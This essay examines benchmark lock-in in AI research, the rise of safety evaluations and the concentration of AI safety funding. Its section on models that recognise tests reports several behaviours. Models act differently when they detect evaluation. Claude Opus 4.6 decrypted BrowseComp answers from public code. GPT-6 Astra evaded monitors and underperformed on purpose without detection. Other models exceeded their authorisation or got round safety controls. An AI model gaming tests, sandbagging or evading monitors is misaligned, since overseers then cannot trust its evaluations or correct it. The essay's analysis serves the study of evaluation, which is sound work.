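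The later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, gives more prominence to the argument that deep learning, which benchmarks had favoured, also made research harder to judge without them. Large neural networks are hard to understand, so reviewers could not easily judge them by theory or by how well they explained anything, which left benchmark scores as the main evidence.

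This feedback is plausible, but publication counts cannot establish it, because they would look the same if the field had simply found a much better method. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing AI with a field that had similar data and computers but judged its work differently, and neither version of the paper does this.

### Convergence on a good method

Benchmarks have a strong record. AI researchers had argued for thirty years without settling which approach worked, and two speech contests did more to settle the question for speech than all that argument. Koch and Peterson accept this. They consider the field's later progress a challenge to the belief that science needs undirected research, and they grant that deep learning is bringing AI closer to its original goal of general intelligence.

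Deep learning has also succeeded with people who do not care about leaderboards. Companies use it in search engines and recommendation systems, where a high benchmark score matters little if the product fails. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for using deep learning to predict protein structures. They had proved their method in a long-running benchmark contest, but biologists value the predictions because they are useful in research.

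If researchers had merely learned to exploit one dataset, their progress should disappear on another. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book that accepts most of the ethical criticism of benchmarks, describes a test of this idea with ImageNot, a dataset built to differ from ImageNet. The models' scores changed, but their ranking stayed much the same. ImageNet therefore seems to have identified the better image classifiers, though the test didn't compare them on qualities that neither dataset measures, such as how much electricity a model uses.

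Deep learning's rise is also evidence that benchmarks can break a lock-in. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had published at leading machine learning venues in the decade before AlexNet. Previously successful scientists and members of established teams were slower to change direction. After 2012, scientists who stayed close to their earlier work tended to publish more papers, but with less impact. These are associations, though Bao and colleagues found that they held up against several other explanations.

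A shared test overcame the protection that, in Arthur's model, the established researchers' lead in skills and tools should have given their methods. Everyone could see a ten-point gap at once, and a gap that large justified the effort of retraining. The test also removed much of the uncertainty that, in Cowan's model, keeps people from returning to an abandoned option. A small group could use it to prove the value of neural networks to everyone else, but only because the group had kept working on them through years of unimpressive scores.

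### Work whose value appears later

Lotfi and colleagues base their argument on those years. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and came to serve another, as when jaw bones became part of the mammalian ear. Research ideas, too, often turn out to matter most for a use nobody planned, but only if someone keeps working on them until then. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make this harder by drawing support away from ideas that do not yet score well.

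Their main example is the neural network, which lost ground to support vector machines in the late 1990s because it did worse on the benchmarks of the day. Another is the LSTM, a network for handling sequences such as speech. Its inventors published it in 1997, but it attracted little notice for about a decade before it powered voice assistants.

Both ideas survived, so at most they are evidence that benchmarks delayed good research. The delay also had another cause, since neural networks needed large datasets and fast chips that researchers did not yet have. More funding in 2000 might have achieved little. The hidden Markov model is a counterexample, because it was out of favour with experts until it did well on a benchmark. Any method of judging research will neglect some good ideas, and the paper does not show that benchmarks neglect more of them than peer review does.

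Lotfi and colleagues offer no new data but cite several large studies. One, of 110,000 AI papers, found that the variety of topics had stopped growing and that private-sector research was less varied than academic research. Another, of 41 million papers across the sciences, found that AI tools raise individual scientists' output while narrowing the range of topics scientists study collectively. These studies support the claim that research is narrowing, but they do not isolate the effect of benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that computing costs, the role of industry and agreement on effective methods also contribute to the narrowing.

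It also concedes that nobody can name the ideas that were lost, and compares the problem to protecting species before anyone knows which will prove useful. This is a reasonable argument for funding some low-scoring work, but it doesn't show how much to spend. The argument is stronger where people disagree about the right answer, as they often do about whether a system is safe, because a score can then settle a question before researchers have agreed on how to ask it.

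### Changing the measure

Researchers replace individual benchmarks easily. The best models now classify about 99.87% of MNIST's digits correctly, so MNIST no longer separates good methods from bad ones, and the field has moved on. A study of sixty language-model benchmarks, cited by Lotfi and colleagues, found that models now routinely reach the top of the scale, and researchers usually respond by building another. Companies also have some freedom to choose among benchmarks, and *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that the ones developers highlight often serve their marketing more than scientific comparison.

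The practice of judging AI research by benchmarks has lasted much longer than any single benchmark, and it has outlasted the dominance of DARPA, which introduced it. DARPA could no longer end the practice, as it could have in 1990 by dropping the common task framework. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. A former head of language research at the Chinese company Baidu told Koch and Peterson that NIST no longer mattered.

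Adopting benchmarks was not a remediable error. DARPA wanted proof that its money was achieving something, but scientists also learned from the contests which methods worked. The decision to report little besides accuracy is more open to criticism. Learning curves, which show how accuracy changes with the amount of training data, were a known alternative, and the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning* had encouraged authors to evaluate their work in several ways. Conference organisers could easily have required them. It is uncertain whether the omission did much damage, because methods that needed less data might still have lost to larger networks.

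Organisers can add other measures and still keep benchmarks, just as the Air Force added a missile and kept its bombers. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* already accepts sound work that doesn't set a benchmark record. Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences rank papers separately by novelty and by performance, then accept the best from each list.

Paying people to create better datasets is unlikely to be enough, because Koch and colleagues found that researchers already create many datasets that other researchers ignore. Several groups need to adopt a new measure together, and DARPA got them to do so by tying its grants to the test.

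## How AI safety came to be measured

DARPA could judge speech recognition by a shared test because everyone agreed on what a correct transcription was. AI safety researchers adopted benchmarks without agreeing on what makes a model honest, fair or safe. Their first benchmarks were sets of questions with fixed answers. ETHICS, from 2020, tests whether a model recognises moral considerations in everyday situations. TruthfulQA, from 2021, contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. BBQ, also from 2021, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer.

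Companies and governments later added tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. All of these are evaluations, meaning structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Their number grew quickly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by European Commission researchers, cites a survey in which about 46% of the safety benchmarks dated from 2023.

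### Safety scores that rose with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether these benchmarks measured anything separate from general ability. Their title is their word for presenting ordinary improvements in AI as improvements in safety. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense.
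2. They combined the twelve results into one capability score for each model, weighting the tests so that the score captured as much of the difference between models as possible. It captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

Full agreement gives a correlation of 100%, and exactly opposite rankings give −100%. In every case a higher safety score means a safer result.

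| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers in conversation suit human preferences | 78.7% |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | It gives the right answer | 76.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | It resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
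| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It says that the answer is unknown | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. A company could raise its scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a larger model. The general ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Comparing the safety benchmarks with that figure makes the problem look slightly worse than it is, because the safety benchmarks were correlated with a combined score from twelve tests, which is less noisy than any single test and so tends to produce higher correlations.

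The formula used for scoring could also determine the result. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. If $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $p_c$ is the share of its answers at that confidence that are right, then

$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big].$$

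The Brier score is the sum of two terms: the calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. If one model always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, and another always gives 90% and is right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09, so the second seems better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the square root of the calibration error term alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

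These correlations are limited evidence because the largest models in the sample were more than a hundred times the size of the smallest, and size will affect almost any score over such a range. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a benchmark is useless for comparing two versions of the same model, one of which has had extra safety training. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, the BBQ questions that give enough information to answer were meant as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, yet Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety.

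Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory, which reasons from large-scale risks down to research problems, is a counterproductive guide for the field. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that verbal argument is a poor way to predict what a benchmark measures. Similar arguments had led researchers to expect that both older tests of altered text and newer jailbreak tests would measure something other than capability, but only the jailbreak tests did. The failure of a benchmark doesn't show that the problem it was meant to measure is unreal.

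### What developers report now

One leading company, Anthropic, has since stopped using several of the old question sets. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on tests and risks that it published with the model in September, has no section on ETHICS, TruthfulQA, MACHIAVELLI or WMDP.

Anthropic still reports BBQ scores five years after the benchmark's release. Mythos 5.1 answered 100% of the ambiguous questions correctly, and two of the three earlier models in the comparison scored at least 99.9%, so those questions are of little use for comparing recent models. Scores on the questions with enough information still vary, from 72.4% to 89.9%, but Ren and colleagues found that scores on this half track capability. Anthropic also reports whether a model's errors lean toward stereotypes, which is closer to what BBQ was designed to measure.

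Anthropic probably keeps using BBQ because it allows comparison with earlier models, an advantage that also helps popular datasets stay popular. That advantage is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic changed its software for running BBQ before this release, and the scores it now gives for earlier models differ slightly from those it first published.

Anthropic tests honesty with MASK, which establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. Unlike TruthfulQA, MASK distinguishes lying from ignorance. Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview, although it beat its predecessors on most tests of ability. The decline came from cases in which the model agreed to write things it knew were false, such as that the moon landing was faked, because it judged that they would do little harm. MASK scores therefore don't simply rise with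 capability, but Anthropic doesn't report how closely MASK or BBQ scores correlate with it, as *Safetywashing* recommended first.

Tests of dangerous capabilities avoid the original problem because a more capable model looks worse on them. WMDP scores correlated with capability about as strongly as TruthfulQA scores did, but in the opposite direction. *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 commentary on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, describes OpenAI's biological tests as mostly capability benchmarks. Such tests can help a developer decide how much protection a model needs, but they don't measure whether the protection works or whether the model would misuse its abilities on its own.

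Models are also starting to pass the thresholds and human averages on these newer tests. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic plans to drop another test, on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, because it doubts that the results show whether a design would work biologically.

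### Who paid for evaluations

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a LessWrong post from October 2024, found that 68% of the $28 million it had recorded in the funder's technical safety grants that year, or about $19 million, was for evaluations and benchmarks.

The figure is rough. It covers only part of the year, and the post's author spent a few hours on the analysis and classified most grants by name alone. The share was also high partly because technical grants for work other than evaluations had fallen, from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and the author projected $10.8 million for all of 2024. If those grants had stayed at their 2023 level, evaluations would have received about a third of the money.

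Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals to test AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Many of the resulting benchmarks measured useful skills. Open Philanthropy gave about $829,000 to the University of Jena for a benchmark in organic chemistry, and about $1 million to Princeton for one in software engineering. In a forum post, *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) objected that at least two grants went to professors who were themselves building agents. Such a benchmark can help society anticipate what agents will soon be able to do, but it also gives developers a target. The 68% therefore includes a good deal of money for measuring capability.

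A larger figure comes from the 2026 dataset of events in the field's history, which counts $96.7 million in grants for evaluations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. Its components are:

| Funder or institute | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute | 36.5 |
| Australia's AI safety institute | 19.7 |
| US AI Safety Institute | 10.0 |
| Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy | 10.0 |
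| EU AI Office | 9.8 |
| AI Safety Fund, run by an industry body | 9.2 |
| Coefficient Giving | 1.5 |

The two counts barely overlap, since this one includes only $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving. Government bodies account for $76 million of the total, and the dataset appears to count all of it as evaluation funding, though safety institutes do other work too. But it counts about $159 million for Britain's institute, which also tests models, as field-building. Moving most of that to evaluations would more than double the total. The figures support the claim that governments began funding evaluations on a large scale in 2024, but not a precise estimate of how much they spent.

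Governments, like DARPA, can act on a test result without settling disputes among researchers, and an institute can test a model it did not build. Funding tests does not by itself make any model safer. The LessWrong analysis raised the concern that evaluations would reveal when dangerous systems emerge without stopping anyone from building them or leading anyone to act. Companies and legislators have responded by writing down in advance what should follow from a result.

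### Evaluations in company policies and law

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to test its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish what it finds. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) describes its tests of dangerous capabilities as "mandated by" that policy. The company's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The same tests can therefore serve both a voluntary commitment and two legal regimes.

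The EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several places, which Eriksson and colleagues list:

| Provision | Role of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Article 15(2) | Measuring the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems |
| Article 51(1) and Annex XIII | Deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" |
| Article 58(2) | Developing benchmarks in sandboxes, where companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision |
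| Articles 66(g) and 68(3) | Having the AI Board and a scientific panel help develop benchmarks |

The first two drafts of the code of practice also gave benchmarks as an example of the best evaluations for assessing the risks of such models.

These rules make it harder to abandon testing. A developer that lost faith in evaluations would still have to run them or persuade regulators to accept something else. The rules do much less to keep any particular test in use, because none of them specifies one. Company thresholds usually describe an ability instead of a score. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's cyber risk as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company can change how it tests for this without changing the threshold.

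This flexibility gives companies a lot of discretion. On a test of the ability to run online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk from manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because models had reached the top of the test's scale and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but a developer could also use them to dismiss an inconvenient result. Replacing an outgrown test before a model scores in that range would leave less doubt about what the result means.

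A company can also stop relying on a test by assuming the worst. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether its models could significantly help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It treats them as if they could and applies the matching safeguards, so the exact score has little effect on the decision. This works when the safeguards are practical. It would be much harder to assume the worst about a model's intentions, because few precautions would then be enough to justify releasing it.

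### Models that recognise tests

Developers use evaluations to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, but the prediction can fail if the model acts differently when it recognises a test. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The company explained that the model often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because the suite consisted of variations on three scenarios, Anthropic assumed that the model usually recognised them even when it did not say so.

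Checking that assumption required a way to look inside the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a set of the model's internal numbers into a description in words, and the second estimates the numbers from that description alone. Anthropic trains the two together to make the estimates match the original numbers, which should favor descriptions that contain real information about what the model is representing.

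Anthropic applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6. On 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, the descriptions showed signs that the model knew it was being tested. On a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the figure was 16%, even though the model never mentioned being tested. In real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training, it was below 1%.

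The descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes mention details that aren't in the text. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the method doesn't label everything a test, though ordinary chats differ from coding problems in many other ways. A bigger gap in the evidence is that these percentages measure recognition of tests, not whether that recognition changes behaviour.

The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the more the results can mislead. Suppose a model would take a destructive action in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 16% of the tests, evaluators would measure a rate of 8.4%, which is still a useful warning. If it recognised 95%, they would measure 0.5% and might conclude that the model was safe. On these assumptions, the Opus 4.6 figures would need only a modest correction, whereas the near-constant recognition that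 Anthropic suspected in Haiku 4.5 would make the test useless.

Tests could also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use, if it misbehaves because it thinks nothing is at stake. When Anthropic examined worrying transcripts, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model took an unauthorised action while seeming to regard its surroundings as fake.

Models can also spoil tests of ability by recognizing them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that the model worked out that a question it was answering came from BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark. It then found the encryption method and password in public code and decrypted all 1,266 answers. After an improved check found three more unintended solutions, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score only slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%.

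Evaluators responded partly by measuring whether models recognize that they are being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model showed significant awareness of being tested, which the model did not always put into words. Anthropic also introduced more detailed measurements of this awareness. The same month, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

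AI developers also turned to evidence from real use, where a model has no test to recognise. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model got round safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company checked. OpenAI now monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers let it use tools. Monitoring can also fail. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its internal monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection.

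Real incidents also lead to new tests. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, questions this result because Astra may have recognised the test, and argues that a misaligned model could pass many of OpenAI's published tests. OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The fall from 48% to zero is encouraging for that kind of task, but it is weak evidence about a model that can tell when it is being tested.

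### Replacing a test and replacing testing

Individual safety tests are not locked in. Anthropic is retiring its DNA test, OpenAI is replacing two of its older tests for the "Critical" level, and most of the early question sets are missing from Anthropic's latest reports. Developers run most of these tests themselves, so they can replace one at the next release without anyone else's agreement. BBQ is still in use even though it has lost much of its usefulness, but keeping it takes few resources and does no great harm when newer measures are used alongside it.

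Reliance on testing is much harder to abandon. Governments have set up institutes to test models, laws refer to testing, and companies have promised to base decisions on the results. Each step makes the next more likely, since institutes need tests to run and regulators can more easily require what institutes and companies already know how to do. When evaluators found that models recognised when they were being tested, they added tests for this and withheld some results, but they kept evaluating. A single company that stopped testing would break its commitments and lose an accepted way of showing that its model was fit for release.

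The reliance on evaluations looks like lock-in, but it isn't clearly an error. Developers need some evidence before they release a model, and nobody has shown that another kind of evidence could replace evaluations. Monitoring begins only once people are using the model, and reading a model's internal numbers is still expensive and unreliable. The continued use of safety scores without checking what they measure is a better example of a remediable error, because *Safetywashing* described the problem and a simple remedy in 2024.

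Developers already have the capability scores needed for that check. But the correlation would mean little if it covered only the four Claude models in Anthropic's BBQ comparison. It needs dozens of models from different companies, all tested the same way. Government institutes that test models from several developers are well placed to collect those results, and regulators could ask for a score's correlation with capability whenever a company offers that score as evidence of safety.

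## One main donor and the researchers it helped train

AI safety researchers outside companies relied on one donor, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, for most of the decade before 2024, when governments began paying for tests of AI models on a large scale. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey by the small-grants platform Manifund, includes figures for eight organisations' AI safety giving in 2025. Coefficient accounts for 72% of their total.

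The main donor in AI safety paid to train researchers, who pass their methods on to the people they teach. This could keep an early choice of research agenda in place even after the donor has changed its mind. Depending on one donor's money is not lock-in by itself, because the donor can stop paying at any time.

### One donor, then briefly two

The 2026 dataset of events in the field's history gives the fullest account of the early funding. It lists each grant, publication or founding of an organisation in a separate row, with a source and a certainty rating.

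Open Philanthropy became the field's first large donor after a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It spent $1.2 million on technical safety research that year, $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. One grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, made up most of the 2017 figure, so the increase is weak evidence of how much research was going on elsewhere. Annual spending peaked at $81.7 million in 2021.

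Several early grants helped create institutions. Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million in 2016 to a new centre at Berkeley under computer scientist Stuart Russell, and $55 million in 2019 to start a policy centre at Georgetown University. In 2021 it gave $9.4 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may have the wrong objectives. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the donor helped Redwood get started and still funds it. In Arthur's model, early money like this has the most influence.

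AI safety gained a second large donor in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the Future Fund. The fund supported causes favoured by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Between February and August it gave $18.7 million in named grants to AI safety, and perhaps $32 million in all. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund dissolved, and some recipients had to return their grants.

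The dataset's author contrasts the $18.7 million with the roughly $160 million that the fund had pledged. The larger figure overstates what AI safety lost, because the fund also supported other causes. The named grants came to less than a quarter of what Open Philanthropy had spent on technical safety the year before. The collapse was probably harder on people who had left jobs or started organisations expecting the money to continue.

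FTX's money also did little to widen the range of research that got funded. In July 2022 FTX's fund gave $6.6 million to Redwood, which received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy the same year. The two donors got their ideas from the same movement, so they were likely to favor the same groups.

In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the head of a wild animal charity says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. AI safety groups have been slow to diversify their funding. Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in early 2025 that many of them got about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures. He noted that the foundation had recently stopped funding many think tanks outside the United States and several kinds of work, including research on whether AI systems could be sentient. Those decisions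 may have been right, but organisations that depended on the foundation had few other places to apply.

### What the dataset leaves out

The dataset records $339 million from public bodies, nearly all of it since 2023, out of $764 million in individual grants its author could identify (44%). More than two thirds of the public money comes from Britain's AI Security Institute and ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research. The author concludes that governments overtook philanthropy around 2023.

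That conclusion doesn't hold for 2025. The author had no annual total for Coefficient after 2024, and Manifund puts philanthropic giving in 2025 at $566 million, which is more than all the government money in the dataset. Some of the government figures are also multi-year budgets, with Canada's covering five years and Australia's covering four.

Public funders do not always choose research independently of private ones. Britain's Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27 million, has backing from Anthropic, OpenAI and some of the philanthropies that also support the field elsewhere.

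The author searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, so a rise in recorded events does not measure how fast the field grew. The dataset also omits what companies spend on their own safety research, a figure they rarely publish. This can make a well-funded topic look underfunded. The dataset contains only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, and its author calculates that the topic has 37 times as many papers as would be expected from that sum. At least part of the gap must come from researchers employed by companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

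Even the figures for Open Philanthropy are uncertain. The organisation has said it spent about $50 million on technical safety in 2024, nearly twice what its public database shows.

### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of the total that funder $i$ gives. The index is 1 if one funder gives everything, and $1/n$ if $n$ funders give equal amounts. Squaring makes large funders count for much more than small ones.

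The table applies the index to Manifund's figures, as updated on 1 November 2026. Coefficient gave $409 million of the $566 million in 2025, a share of 0.722, whose square is 0.522.

| Funder | Given in 2025, $ millions | Squared share | Expected in 2026, $ millions | Squared share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 0.5218 | 1,000 | 0.2916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0.0182 |
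| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 0.0112 | 200 | 0.0117 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 0.0028 | 100 | 0.0029 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 0 | 100 | 0.0029 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 0.0038 | 64 | 0.0012 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0.0006 |
| Six smaller funders, squared separately | 32 | 0.0011 | 93 | 0.0007 |
| Total | 566 | 0.541 | 1,852 | 0.330 |

The index falls from 0.54 in 2025, equivalent to about 1.8 equal funders, to a forecast 0.33 in 2026, equivalent to three. Coefficient's share is forecast to drop from 72% to 54%, although the amount it gives would more than double.

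The 2025 column is mostly grants already awarded, some of which pay out over several years, while the 2026 column is largely plans. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. If a fifth of it went to work other than AI safety, the index would be 0.28. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but had not published a list of them by November. Without its $250 million, the index would be 0.42. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down.

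Public records account for about $527 million of Coefficient's $1 billion. Coefficient's database lists $287 million for 2026 in the two funds that Manifund counts. Manifund found another $240 million in announcements, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and at least $70 million over two years for Redwood. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $63 million in grants. Lightcone Commons, which pools money from several donors, expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round but had published no results.

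Some money also appears on the list twice. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million to spend over three years, and BlueDot is now listed as a funder itself. Another fund on the list passes some of its grants through Manifund.

The same donor can also supply money in several rows of the table. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants and planned to put about $5 million into Lightcone's first round. Adding these sums to Coefficient's raises the index from 0.33 to 0.35. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among that research group's main supporters, so having several funders protects a group less than it seems to.

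Dividing money by its source can also exaggerate concentration. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons use panels of part-time evaluators, some of whom disagree strongly with one another about AI, and Moskovitz does not choose their grants in the way that Coefficient's staff choose Coefficient's. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed more than $1 billion across all causes that year, including over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

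The few people who evaluate grants have more influence over the choice of research agendas than the donors do. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A recruitment post may exaggerate the importance of the job, but a billion dollars divided among a few dozen evaluators does imply sums of that size.

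### How training passes on an agenda

Most people enter AI safety research through a mentor. The best-known programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), matches people early in their careers with established researchers. The mentor usually supplies the problem and teaches the methods. The trainee writes up a result and then applies for jobs or grants with the mentor's recommendation. Some trainees later become mentors and teach what they know.

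A simple model shows why the first few mentors matter. Suppose a field begins with one mentor for agenda A and one for agenda B. Each newcomer picks a mentor at random, adopts that mentor's agenda and becomes a mentor too. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. A's share of the field eventually settles, and it is as likely to do so near 10% as near 50% or 90%. Where it settles depends largely on which mentors the first newcomers happen to pick. If the field begins with 50 mentors for each agenda instead, A's share ends up between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time.

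Early funding has a large effect in this model for the same reason. Adding ten mentors for B at the start would greatly change the split between the agendas. Once there are 500 researchers and 70% of them follow A, the same ten would only cut A's share to about 69%. Unlike in Arthur's model, neither agenda dies out, because training alone preserves the field's early mix. One agenda takes over only if something else favours the larger group, such as more jobs for people who know its methods.

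Some evidence suggests that mentors influence methods. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human participants. Bo and colleagues found that such research was less common than its perceived value would suggest. Many respondents reported tensions with their mentors, institutions or sectors over this work. Technical researchers valued it less than others did and collaborated less across disciplines. The respondents were mostly academics found through one conference, so the results may not apply to programmes such as MATS.

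Demand from students can also change what mentors teach. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, some academics who study language took up one branch of interpretability because so many students wanted supervisors for it. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described the incentives in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The branch's popularity attracts supervisors, who make room for more students. This kind of feedback could let one agenda crowd out others.

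Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that a place is now nearly as hard to get as one at Harvard. These figures show strong demand to enter the field, but not whether the programme changes what people study. Applicants may already share a mentor's interests. To separate the programme's effect from those existing interests, a programme could compare the later work of people who narrowly won a place with that of people who narrowly missed one, as Howell and colleagues did with Air Force contractors. It would also need to record which mentor each trainee had.

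A small set of donors pays for much of this training. BlueDot, for example, began by running courses on AI safety and started giving grants on a large scale in 2026. By November it had made 1,181 small grants averaging about $3,000, and 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to people changing careers. In September, Coefficient handed its own career-change programme to BlueDot, which also offers to introduce founders of new projects to Coefficient. A newcomer could therefore take a course, change careers and start an organisation with money largely from the same donor at each stage.

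Small grants used to depend less on Coefficient. The Long-Term Future Fund, which raised money from many donors, made between 100 and 200 a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. BlueDot now makes far more small grants than that fund ever did, and faster. This helps applicants, even if it leaves more of them dependent on Coefficient's judgment of BlueDot.

### A close community that publishes quickly

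In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that community-building and research in AI safety reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, find the community's forums, take a job on the advice of people there and then post research for the same readers. Ahmed and colleagues include the FTX grants in this account because many went to projects that strengthened the community and spread its ideas. The community survived the loss of that money, which suggests that its social ties are more durable than any one donor's funding.

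Transformer describes how closely those ties overlap with funding. Researchers, company staff and grantmakers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices and friends, and sometimes homes. People also move between these roles. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has hired from AI companies, Coefficient and Longview. Transformer published the criticism even though Coefficient is its main funder.

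Many researchers in this community post their work on LessWrong or the more selective AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, they have to earn the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

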